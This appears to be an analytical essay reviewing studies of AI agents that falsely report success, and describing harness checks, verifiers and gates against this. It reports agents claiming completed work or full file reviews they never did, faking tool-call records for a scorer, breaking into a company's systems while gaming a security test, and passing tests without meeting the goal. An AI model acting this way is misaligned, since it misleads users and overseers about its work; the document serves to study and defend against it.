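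False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the runs that Advani inspected, it reasoned that an action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

The phrase search is imprecise. A human reader agreed with it on 91.5% of 200 runs, but this sample left out the ambiguous ones. If all the ambiguous runs were false successes, the overall share would rise from 36% to 56%. The search also doesn't identify which action a phrase refers to. If an agent truthfully reports "your address has been updated" but the run failed because of a missing refund, the run would count as a false success. Conversely, a run in which the agent asks "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure even if the agent has not noticed any problem.

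In telecom, the customer can also act on the system, for example by changing a setting on the phone and seeing whether it works. Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims, since the customer can contradict them. The search phrases may also suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. "Your internet is working again" matches none of them, so it would count as ambiguous. But even if all the ambiguous telecom runs were false successes, the share would be about 21%, less than half the rate in the other two domains. The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain, because telecom is the only domain of this kind, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many other ways.

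### Older agents on personal apps

Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where agents handle tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani did not need a phrase search. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, agents had reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

The figure is weak evidence about current models because it comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which were all several generations old by 2026 and failed most of the tasks. It also depends on which runs are counted. Advani excluded two agent designs that never wrote "fail", and all runs that stopped without a status. Counting the runs without a status from the remaining two designs as failures would lower the figure to about 49%.

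False claims of success were more common where failures were harder to see. They made up 94.5% of the failures with an explicit status on music tasks, which mostly involve reading data, and 65.2% on shopping tasks, where a missing order is easier to notice. The share was also higher on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that reported failure. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped searching early without recognizing that anything was missing.

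### Why model judges missed false successes

A developer might ask another language model to read each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. To test such judges, Advani used a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success:

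AUROC = P(score of a false success > score of a true success)

AUROC is the share of pairs of one false success and one true success in which the false success has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true successes score 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the judge tends to score true successes higher than false ones.

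Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, read a selection of the tau2-bench runs under five different instructions. The highest score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.58 with the whole conversation, and 0.63 when it also had the official task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

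Advani argues that confident language misled the judges. When they compared false successes with honest failures, their AUROC was only 0.18 to 0.30. Both kinds of run had failed, so judges that recognized failure would have shown no strong preference, but these judges consistently rated the runs that admitted failure as worse. However, if the closing message were the whole problem, removing it should have raised the scores far more than it did. A tau2-bench run can fail because of one wrong value in an otherwise normal tool call, and the judges may have overlooked such details.

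Simple classifiers that counted words and two-word phrases did better. They gave more weight to terms that appeared in few runs, and learned from labelled examples which terms went with false success. On tasks absent from their training data, two versions scored 0.83 and 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters also scored 0.83. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.67 to 0.69, which means that much of what it learned was specific to the business.

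This comparison favours the classifiers. They trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no such examples. The labels came from a search for certain phrases, and the classifier's most useful features included the same phrases: "has been", "successfully" and "I cannot". Every false success contained one of the search phrases by definition, but true successes didn't have to. Advani tested for this in two ways. Hiding the 30 most useful features barely changed the result, and removing the closing message lowered AUROC only to 0.92. But in these tests the same tasks could appear in the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

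Advani also reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each could flag the same share of runs. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. These rates are not comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up roughly 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's. If half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes.

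The AppWorld judges' best score of 0.54 is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. The agent failed in every run in that test and admitted it in half of them. The judges had to say whether the agent had succeeded, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5.

Model judges did better in *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that faced missing files, broken tools and unavailable sources. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.72 to 0.84 at spotting reports that hid these failures. A missing file leaves an error message in the record, which is easier to find than a wrong entry in a database. Whether model judges fail, as they did on tau2-bench, therefore seems to depend on how clearly the record shows the problem. An agent's own evaluator can also detect a problem and then dismiss it, as the evaluator in Anthropic's harness did in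 early runs.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether agents did the work they reported. It uses five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in each task fit into the model's context window, and nothing in the environment is broken. The agent is prompted to explain how it scoped its review.

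A file counts as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls, which is a lenient measure of reading. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of opened and unopened files, so it did not have to work out from the record what the agent had done.

The test covered twelve models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Eight ran in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, which show what the gaps cost the user:

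| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4 |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8 |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0 |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2 |

In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but the admission gave their users a reason to look further.

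Models rank differently depending on which kind of misleading report is counted. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs, the fewest of any model, but it left a gap unmentioned in 54 others. All 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed a full review. Overall, 59% of Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 76% of Grok 4.6's and 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

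These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long, tedious reading, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also adjusted the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the Claude models look worse.

### Progress reports during a run

Wang, Wang and Wu studied the reports agents make during a task. They used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench and told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but had more to do, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state.

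Seven of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually supplied a tag, and four usually left it out. The results for four generations of OpenAI models show a clear shift (correct tags in per cent):

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
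| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The older models usually erred by reporting too little progress. Across the five models that did worst during the work, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage the agent had already passed. The other 10% to 18% marked the task complete when it was not. For GPT-4.1, which was wrong most of the time, this range would mean roughly one in eleven to one in six of its reports during the work was a premature claim of completion.

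GPT-6 Astra made no such mistakes during the work, but often failed to report that it had finished. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where the right outcome was to transfer the customer to a person, or in 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed the repair. In the remaining 75 cases, it was right 65 times. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is arguably good practice, even if the environment's records already show that the problem is fixed. GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its messages in extra formatting, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The table ignores this formatting, but a harness that parsed the tags strictly would have found no valid report from GPT-6 Astra.

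In a second experiment, the researchers scripted the task up to a point where one step remained. For example, a user had asked to move a meeting and notify the participants, and only the meeting had been moved. Nine models from 2025 and 2026 falsely reported completion 6.2% of the time. The rate rose to 64.4% when the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and said that another system would carry it out, even though the step still hadn't been done. Because the researchers made both changes together, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered, but it suggests that models easily confuse finishing their own part with finishing the whole task.

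### Robots that stop too soon or not at all

Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether agents in simulated houses complete their tasks and whether they report the outcome correctly. The agent sees only what a camera on its body would show and is not told whether its actions have worked. It must end each task with a report such as "success", "fail" or "the lamp is on", and a program compares this report with the true state of the house. Each run gets one score for whether the house ends in the required state, and a stricter score that also requires a correct report.

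Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about equally often, but InternVL correctly reported it much less often. Doubao reached the state in 40.4% of runs and also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all runs. For InternVL, the figures were 39.9% and 17.4%. In about half of the runs in which InternVL reached the required state, it kept going until it ran out of steps, mostly walking around.

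Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) did so falsely at the end of 69.9% of all its runs, and GPT-5.4 (2026) did so in 54.0%. In 65% to 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal and had not even moved closer to the object it was supposed to find or change.

Rates were lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control a robot by writing code. Three agent configurations made 75 attempts each, and they falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. The benchmark separately counts attempts in which the agent made no claim, because an agent that runs out of time has not misjudged whether it succeeded.

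### Why the rates cannot be ranked

All these studies found agents that reported success after failing, and the studies that compared several models found large differences between them. They also agree that doing the work and reporting on it are partly separate abilities. One GPT-5.5 run on tau2-bench succeeded even though both of its reports during the work were wrong. But the headline percentages measure different things:

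| Study | What counts as a false report | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | A confident phrase at the end of a failed run | 36% | All failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | The status "success" after a failed run | 75.8% | Failed runs with a status |
| Smyth and colleagues | A claim to have read files that the agent never opened | 52.8% | Incomplete reviews |
| Wang, Wang and Wu | The tag "complete" while work remains | 10–18% | Wrong tags during the work |
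| Chen, Fang and colleagues | A final report that contradicts the state of the house | 54.0% for GPT-5.4 | All runs |
| *CodeActionBench* | A claim of success after a failed attempt | 15.0–34.2% | Failed attempts |

The same run can count as a false report in one study and not in another. Suppose an agent opens 39 of 40 files, finds every defect and writes that it has read all 40. Smyth and colleagues would record a false claim of full coverage, but the run would pass a test of the outcome, so it could not be a false success in Advani's sense. If an agent reads all 40 files and confidently gives the wrong verdict, the run would be a false success in Advani's sense, but Smyth and colleagues would not record a false claim of coverage.

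### Why agents claim work they have not done

An agent may misread the state of its work. This is plausible for the household agents, which must judge from camera images whether an action succeeded. Chen, Fang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correct reports hardly increased, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points. This was only a partial test, because the signals described single actions and gave no information about the goal.

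Misreading is a less plausible explanation for the file reviews, because the record of opened files was in the agent's own context. It is still possible, since models lose track of earlier steps in long runs. But random forgetting would presumably also make agents understate their coverage at times, and it would not explain why so many reports claimed a full review.

Another explanation is that the agent imitates how successful runs end. Customer service examples usually close with a confirmation, and a model trained on them may write one whether or not the task is done. The two excluded AppWorld designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", which looks more like a fixed ending than a judgment. The household agents that reported success without having moved may also have been using the report as a standard way to exit. Chen, Fang and colleagues point out that their test can't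 distinguish this from a sincere mistake.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could have encouraged models to report unfinished work as done. If a grader can't tell a convincing summary from finished work, training rewards the summary. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have penalized a false report, and the problem would appear only on longer tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

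One developer's account gives this some support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model (2025) to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and they still claimed a full review in 48.4% of the reviews they left incomplete. The change may still have had an effect, but nobody has published the rate for a GPT-5.6 model trained without it. A model may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

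Deception is a stronger charge than any of these, because it requires that the agent has some internal grasp that its claim is false and makes the claim in order to mislead. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations, at each step, of three small models from 2025 (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B). It identified misleading reports with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, and often estimated a high risk before the agent had written its report. The models' internal states therefore contain information related to the false report, which could be a representation of the lie or a trace of the error message or the task's difficulty. Xu and colleagues decline to call the behaviour deception because they lack evidence about intent.

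The agent's instructions also affected how often it gave misleading reports. Qwen3-8B gave one in 73.6% of runs with a neutral prompt and in 33.1% with a prompt that asked it to state failures and limitations. Gemma's rate fell from 57.9% to 37.7%. The models were therefore able to recognize the failure in many of the runs they misreported. The drop is about equally consistent with habit, training and deception as causes of the false reports, since a request for honesty could counteract any of them.

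The clearest signs of deliberate concealment come from a more extreme case in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of tool calls faked by agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records. Faking a record takes steps that a habitual "all done" does not, so the incident shows what current agents can do under some conditions but doesn't explain ordinary false reports.

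The explanations also overlap. Training that rewards apparent success could produce a harmless-looking habit in one model and deliberate concealment in another. Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate them:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the state | Show it an accurate account of the state just before it reports | Most false claims disappear |
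| It imitates confident endings | Keep the evidence the same, but ask for a status for each requirement in place of a closing message | Reports become accurate without new information |
| Training rewarded the appearance of success | Train copies of one model with graders that see only the report or that also check the state | The copies graded on reports alone make more false claims |
| It deceives | Ask separately what it did, and vary whether it expects anyone to check | It gives an accurate account when asked, but a false one to the user, especially when it expects no check |

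The honesty prompt in *MCAIR* and the action signals in the household test come closest to these experiments, but neither isolates one explanation. On present evidence, the most plausible shared explanation is training that rewards apparent completion, because it would account for false claims in such different settings. It is also the hardest to test for anyone outside the companies that train the models.

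### What carries over to subtasks

Most of these figures describe what an agent reports to a user at the end of a whole task. A subtask report usually goes to a planner or a harness, and the next subtask begins immediately. The whole-task rates may not apply to these reports. In the results on progress tags, GPT-5.5 was accurate at the end of a task and mostly wrong in the middle, while GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse.

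Splitting a task into subtasks creates the risk that an agent will mistake finishing a part for finishing the whole. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims by coding agents and finds that 69.3% of them overstate the success of the task. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request the user wanted updated was tied to a different branch, so it never received the changes. Another agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still built and reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page needed the same change. Both agents had finished the steps they listed. In 56 cases, the agent took an intermediate result, such as a passed check, as proof that the whole function worked.

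Delegating to subagents can also lead to false reports. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on their review tasks, requiring subagents in some runs and forbidding them in others. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model, and for the Claude models this share was higher than without subagents. Some of that increase may be because different reviews remained incomplete. But a lead agent that relies on subagents also has less direct evidence of what they did. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

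Even a low rate of false success per subtask can affect a large share of long runs. If each of twelve subtasks independently had the 6% rate that Advani found for whole customer-service tasks, a little over half of all runs would contain at least one subtask falsely reported as done. The true rate for subtasks could be lower, because they are shorter, or higher, because no customer is there to object. Some false reports would also become apparent when a later subtask needed the missing work.

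Other false reports of completion would become harder to detect with every handoff. An executor that starts with a fresh context may have only a note that the level editor is finished, without the record that could contradict it.

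## How to check a subtask before moving on

A false report of completion does the least damage if the harness catches it before the next subtask begins.

### The checking procedure

1. Before the work begins, the planner writes a completion test, which states what must be true in the environment once the agent has reached the subgoal.
2. When the executor stops, the harness collects evidence from the environment by running the program, querying the database or opening the page.
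3. A verifier other than the executor compares this evidence with the test.
4. If the work passes, the harness saves the state and starts the next subtask. If it fails, the executor tries again, or the planner splits the subtask further or writes a new plan.

For the airline agent that falsely announced a $686 refund, a program could test whether the database shows a $686 refund to the customer's card. The result would not depend on the agent's closing message.

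A test written after the work may merely describe what the executor built. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the planner therefore writes the checks for each subtask along with the subtask. It uses Python tests for strict requirements and broader checks for meaning. It also gives every input and output a name and a structure, so a test can refer to a result that does not exist yet. A planner that misreads the request can still put the same mistake into both the subtask and its test.

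The verifier needs only the evidence that bears on the test. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) gives a second model only the subtask's intended effect and the contents of the files the subtask should have changed. This makes the verdicts more consistent and lets a smaller model do the checking, but the verifier cannot notice damage to any other file.

Marking a subtask only as "done" also leaves out who checked what. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends a record that names the standard, the evidence, the verifier and the remaining risk. For a proposed change to shared code, the record might show that the executor has reported its tests complete, but that independent verification and approval are still pending.

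If a subtask fails its check because the executor made a slip, it makes sense to retry. If the subtask was too long, the agent can split it, as in ADaPT. If the subgoal itself was wrong, the agent needs a new plan. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) use a model judge to decide whether to proceed, retry or replan. When replanning, the model writes new subgoals from the current state if it decides the old plan can be saved, and otherwise starts a new plan from scratch.

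The harness also needs a rule for what to do when the remedy fails. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and found little support for structured escalation, meaning a fixed sequence of increasingly strong measures. Its framework combines a local fix with a decision about where the run continues and which earlier state to restore, though the paper demonstrates it on only one agent. A simple escalation rule would be to retry the subtask once, then split it, then replan, then ask a person.

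### What a check is worth

Suppose a task has ten subtasks and the executor completes each correctly with probability p = 95%. Without checks, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose a verifier catches a share d of failed first attempts and wrongly rejects a share f of good ones. After a rejection, the executor redoes the subtask once, with the same 95% chance of success, and the harness accepts the second attempt unchecked.

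The subtask can end correctly in three ways. The first attempt is right and passes, or it is right but the executor has to redo it and succeeds again, or it is wrong and the executor corrects it after the verifier catches the failure. The total probability is

P = p(1 − f) + p × f × p + (1 − p) × d × p = p × [1 + (1 − p)(d − f)]

| Failures caught (d) | Good work rejected (f) | Success per subtask | All ten succeed | Attempts per subtask |
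|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 95.0% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | 96.4% | 69% | 1.02 |
| 30% | 30% | 95.0% | 60% | 1.30 |
| 80% | 0 | 98.8% | 89% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 10% | 98.3% | 84% | 1.14 |
| 100% | 0 | 99.8% | 98% | 1.05 |

The gain in reliability from checking depends on the difference between d, the share of bad work the verifier rejects, and f, the share of good work it rejects. A verifier that rejects good and bad work equally often makes the run longer without making it more reliable. Even a modest false-alarm rate wastes effort, because good work is much more common than bad. If 5% of subtasks are done wrong, with d = 80% and f = 10%, about 70% of rejections are of correct work.

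These figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but an executor that misunderstood the subtask will probably misunderstand it again. If only half the retries after a caught failure succeed, the verifier that catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms increases the success rate to 74% instead of 89%. A verifier that explains what went wrong should therefore be more useful than one that only rejects.

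Checking adds work, which can be measured by counting one attempt at a subtask as one unit. Without checks, a run takes 10 units and succeeds 60% of the time, so a user who recognizes failed runs and restarts them needs 16.7 units on average to get a correct result. The verifier that catches 80% of failures lowers this average if it raises no false alarms and each check takes less than 0.44 units. The limit falls to 0.28 units if this verifier also rejects a tenth of good work. For the verifier that catches only 30% of failures, the limit is 0.15 units, assuming no false alarms.

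A test program that runs in seconds easily stays below these limits, but a model that clicks through a whole application may exceed them, especially when the executor is already reliable. If each subtask succeeds 99.5% of the time, a run of ten succeeds 95% of the time without checks, and the 80% verifier saves work only if a check takes less than 4% of the work of the subtask. Anthropic's engineer observed the same shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With the newer model, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the executor handled well alone, but it still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's abilities. A user who cannot recognize a failed run has more reason to use checks than this calculation implies.

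### The feature-list harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes applying much of this procedure to requests such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The resulting Sonnet 4.5 harness started each session with a fresh agent. According to the post, even Opus 4.5 falls short on such a request without further help.

Without the harness, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that several features existed and declare the job done.

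Agents marked features as complete without testing them properly. They changed the code and sometimes ran unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, or sent a request to the server. But they did not always notice that a feature failed when a user tried it from start to finish.

As their main remedy, the developers had an "initializer" agent expand the request into a list of more than 200 features in the first session. Each entry had a description, test steps and a field recording whether the feature passed, and every feature started out marked as failing. One entry required the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation. To test it, the agent had to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation existed, that the chat area showed its welcome state and that the conversation appeared in the sidebar.

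With this list, a later session could no longer take visible progress as proof that the project was finished, because it could read how many features were still failing. Each session followed a routine:

1. It read the progress notes and the history of code changes.
2. It chose the most important unfinished feature from the list.
3. It started the application and ran a basic test, such as sending a chat message and receiving a reply, to find anything the last session had broken.
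4. It built the one feature, tested it in a browser as a user would, and only then marked it as passing.
5. It saved the code with a description of the change and updated the notes.

Browser tests helped the agent find bugs that were not apparent from the code. However, the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through the browser tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic does not report success rates with and without the harness, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

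The list's safety also depended on the agents following instructions. The developers told the coding agents to change only the pass field and strongly warned them against deleting or rewriting tests. They stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. The AI Engineer talk on this harness points out that the format does not prevent destructive edits. A stricter harness could make the list read-only for the executor and let only the verifier change a feature's status.

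That would also have addressed the larger weakness of letting the agent that built a feature decide whether it passed. In Anthropic's later harness, a separate evaluator made this decision. The harness's engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an executor critical of its own work.

### Refusing to end the run before the count is met

A harness can also prevent the agent from stopping. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Push Your Agent* on tasks with a numerical target. In one set of tasks, the agent searched three open-source software projects for items matching a description, such as test files or documentation, and submitted their identifiers. It had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 valid items within a limit of 30 to 180 steps.

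A program with a hidden list of valid items checked every submission. If Dₜ is the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted by step t, and V(x) is 1 when the verifier accepts item x, then progress is

valid_countₜ = |{x ∈ Dₜ : V(x) = 1}|

The task is complete when this count reaches the target N. Submitting the same item twice does not increase the count. Cai and colleagues define false completion as ending the run with a claim that the task is complete while the count is below N. Premature stopping means ending the run without that claim, or asking the user a question, before the count reaches N.

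The researchers compared an ordinary harness with two others. The gated harness blocks any attempt to stop before the verifier has accepted N items. The tracking harness has the same gate, and it also removes repeated submissions and remembers which search pages the agent has seen. Each figure is the percentage of 36 tasks completed, using either the researchers' own agent loop or LangGraph, a framework for building agents:

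| Model and agent | Ordinary | Gated | Gated with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025), own loop | 2.8 | 8.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 8.3 | 2.8 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), own loop | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 30.6 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), own loop | 30.6 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7 | 22.2 | 77.8 |

The gate alone helped little. For GPT-4.1 in LangGraph, the gain was 8.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 22.2), which could be due to chance. In the ordinary harness, only 3 of this agent's 36 runs had stopped early, while 22 had run out of steps, and a gate cannot help when the agent never tries to stop. GPT-5.4 in LangGraph had stopped early in 21 runs, but the gate raised its successes only from 6 to 8. When the gate made it continue, it mostly resubmitted items it had already found.

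Tracking made the larger difference. In a breakdown with GPT-4.1 in LangGraph, removing duplicates did no better than the gate alone, and remembering search pages raised success to 44.4%. The rest of the gain came when the harness also kept items from the search results and submitted them, so part of the improvement reflects work done by the harness rather than the agent. Submitting every candidate works well here because the success measure does not penalize rejected submissions, but it would work badly if a person had to review each one.

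Each task in a second set had a target of 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a column in a data file. No run with the ordinary or gated harness reached its target. With a harness that tracked unfinished jobs and sent the agent back to them, GPT-4.1 mini completed 50.0% of tasks, GPT-4.1 29.2% and GPT-5.4 25.0%. But without tracking, GPT-5.4 had no jobs accepted in 96 runs, which looks more like trouble with the procedure for submitting work than stopping too soon.

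Cai and colleagues measured usage in steps, not tokens or money. On the small jobs, GPT-4.1 used up its step budget in 79% of ordinary runs and in every gated run. The gate raised the average number of accepted jobs per run from about 1.0 to 2.5, but the extra steps never produced a finished task.

A gate should also let an agent report that a subtask can't be completed. This one blocks questions to the user, so an agent that learned only 40 valid items existed would have to keep searching for 50 until its budget ran out. The benchmark's tasks were designed to be achievable, but a user's request may be impossible.

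Stronger models needed less support. GPT-5.4 completed 72.2% of the search tasks with either of two general-purpose memory systems and no gate, while GPT-4.1 mini completed at most 5.6% that way. Large targets were still difficult for commercial coding agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items and remaining work did not change these numbers.

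### Subgoals met in letter only

Work can pass its check without reaching the subgoal. Suppose the "New Chat" button creates a new conversation but also deletes the previous one. The feature would still pass its test, because none of its steps involves checking the old conversation. The executor may not have intended this. It built what the test described, and the test didn't include keeping the old conversation, which any user would have expected.

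An executor that can read the test may try to pass it without completing the subgoal. It can write code that returns the right answer only for the test's input, or add a button that changes colour when clicked but does nothing else. The harness can make this harder by hiding some of the checks or changing their inputs, but it cannot hide all the criteria because the executor needs them to know what to build.

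Grading criteria can shape the work in unintended ways. In an experiment on website design, an Anthropic engineer gave both the executor and the evaluator the grading criteria. The criteria said that the best designs are of museum quality, and this phrase pushed the results towards one visual style.

Checks on separate subtasks can also miss errors in how the results fit together. The agents in *VReAct* (2026) answer questions in several steps, and a gate checks that each intermediate answer exists, has the right type and is supported by a source. Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born, and the agent finds a different film with the same title. Sources would support the answers about that film's director and his birthplace, so every answer would pass even though the final one is wrong. *VReAct* reports an error of this kind that none of its gates could detect.

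In that pilot study, only 1 of 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of 15 without a plan. Undetected errors were one cause, and the step limit was another. Four subtasks shared twelve steps, so each had just enough to search, read and answer, but not to reword a failed search. The sample is very small, but these runs show why a harness should test the combined result against the original request, even when every subtask has passed.

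Some qualities, such as whether a web page is beautiful, have no test. For the website designs, the engineer used four criteria instead: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. He gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would match his. The scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. In the music program, the evaluator could check the controls but not hear the result.

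Tests, model judges and people therefore have different weaknesses:

| | Tests | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Exact states, such as a refund in a database | Results that can take many acceptable forms | Taste, and whether the result is what the user meant |
| What they tend to miss | Anything the test's writer left out | Small wrong details, and faults they notice but excuse | Faults that do not show in ordinary use |
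| How work can pass without reaching the subgoal | It fits the test's inputs, or the agent edits the test | It looks polished, or comes with a confident report | It looks right on a quick inspection |
| Cost | Effort to write, then little per run | Tokens for every check | Time and waiting for every check |

People are not a perfect standard either, and the two experts who classified failed runs for Wang, Bai and colleagues did not always agree.

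Combining verifiers helps if they miss different failures. If a test catches 60% of failures and a model judge independently catches 50%, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, though their false alarms also add up. Verifiers that rely on the same evidence will miss many of the same failures, so a judge that opens the application adds more to a set of code tests than one that rereads the code. Human review is most useful for matters of taste and for approving actions that the agent cannot undo, such as sending a refund.

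## Whether working through subgoals makes an agent a satisficer

When the last subtask has passed its check, an agent can end the run or look for more to do. Stopping seems natural because the checks test whether a result is good enough, not whether a better one exists. This resembles Simon's satisficer, which accepts the first result above a threshold. If whole runs also work this way, agents that split their tasks may be less likely to pursue a badly chosen goal to extremes.

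### The argument from thresholds

The argument that such an agent is a satisficer has three steps:

1. A subgoal is a condition that either holds or does not. The "New Chat" button opens a fresh conversation, or it fails to.
2. Once the condition holds, the agent moves on. It gains nothing by making the button better than the test requires.
3. The list of subgoals is finite, and the run ends when the last one passes.

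An optimizer would compare several versions of the button before moving on. After finishing the last feature, it would consider whether it could still improve the application.

This describes some agents correctly, but a threshold on each subtask leaves several other choices open. The planner may have compared fifty plans and kept the one with the highest expected score, so that the executor is working through an optimized plan one threshold at a time. An agent can satisfice in one part of its work and optimize in another:

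| Part of the work | A satisficer | An optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | Takes the first plan that should work | Compares plans and takes the best |
| Carrying out a subtask | Keeps the first result that passes | Looks for the best or cheapest result that passes |
| Outer loop, after the list is finished | Ends the run | Writes new subtasks while the score can still rise |

### What happens after the list is finished

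Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a web page load faster. The agent compresses the images, removes unused code and caches responses to frequent requests. Each change passes its test, and the load time falls from 3 seconds to 2.1. An outer loop with a threshold of 2.5 seconds would end the run here, while one that minimises load time would keep adding subtasks. The first three subtasks would look the same in both cases.

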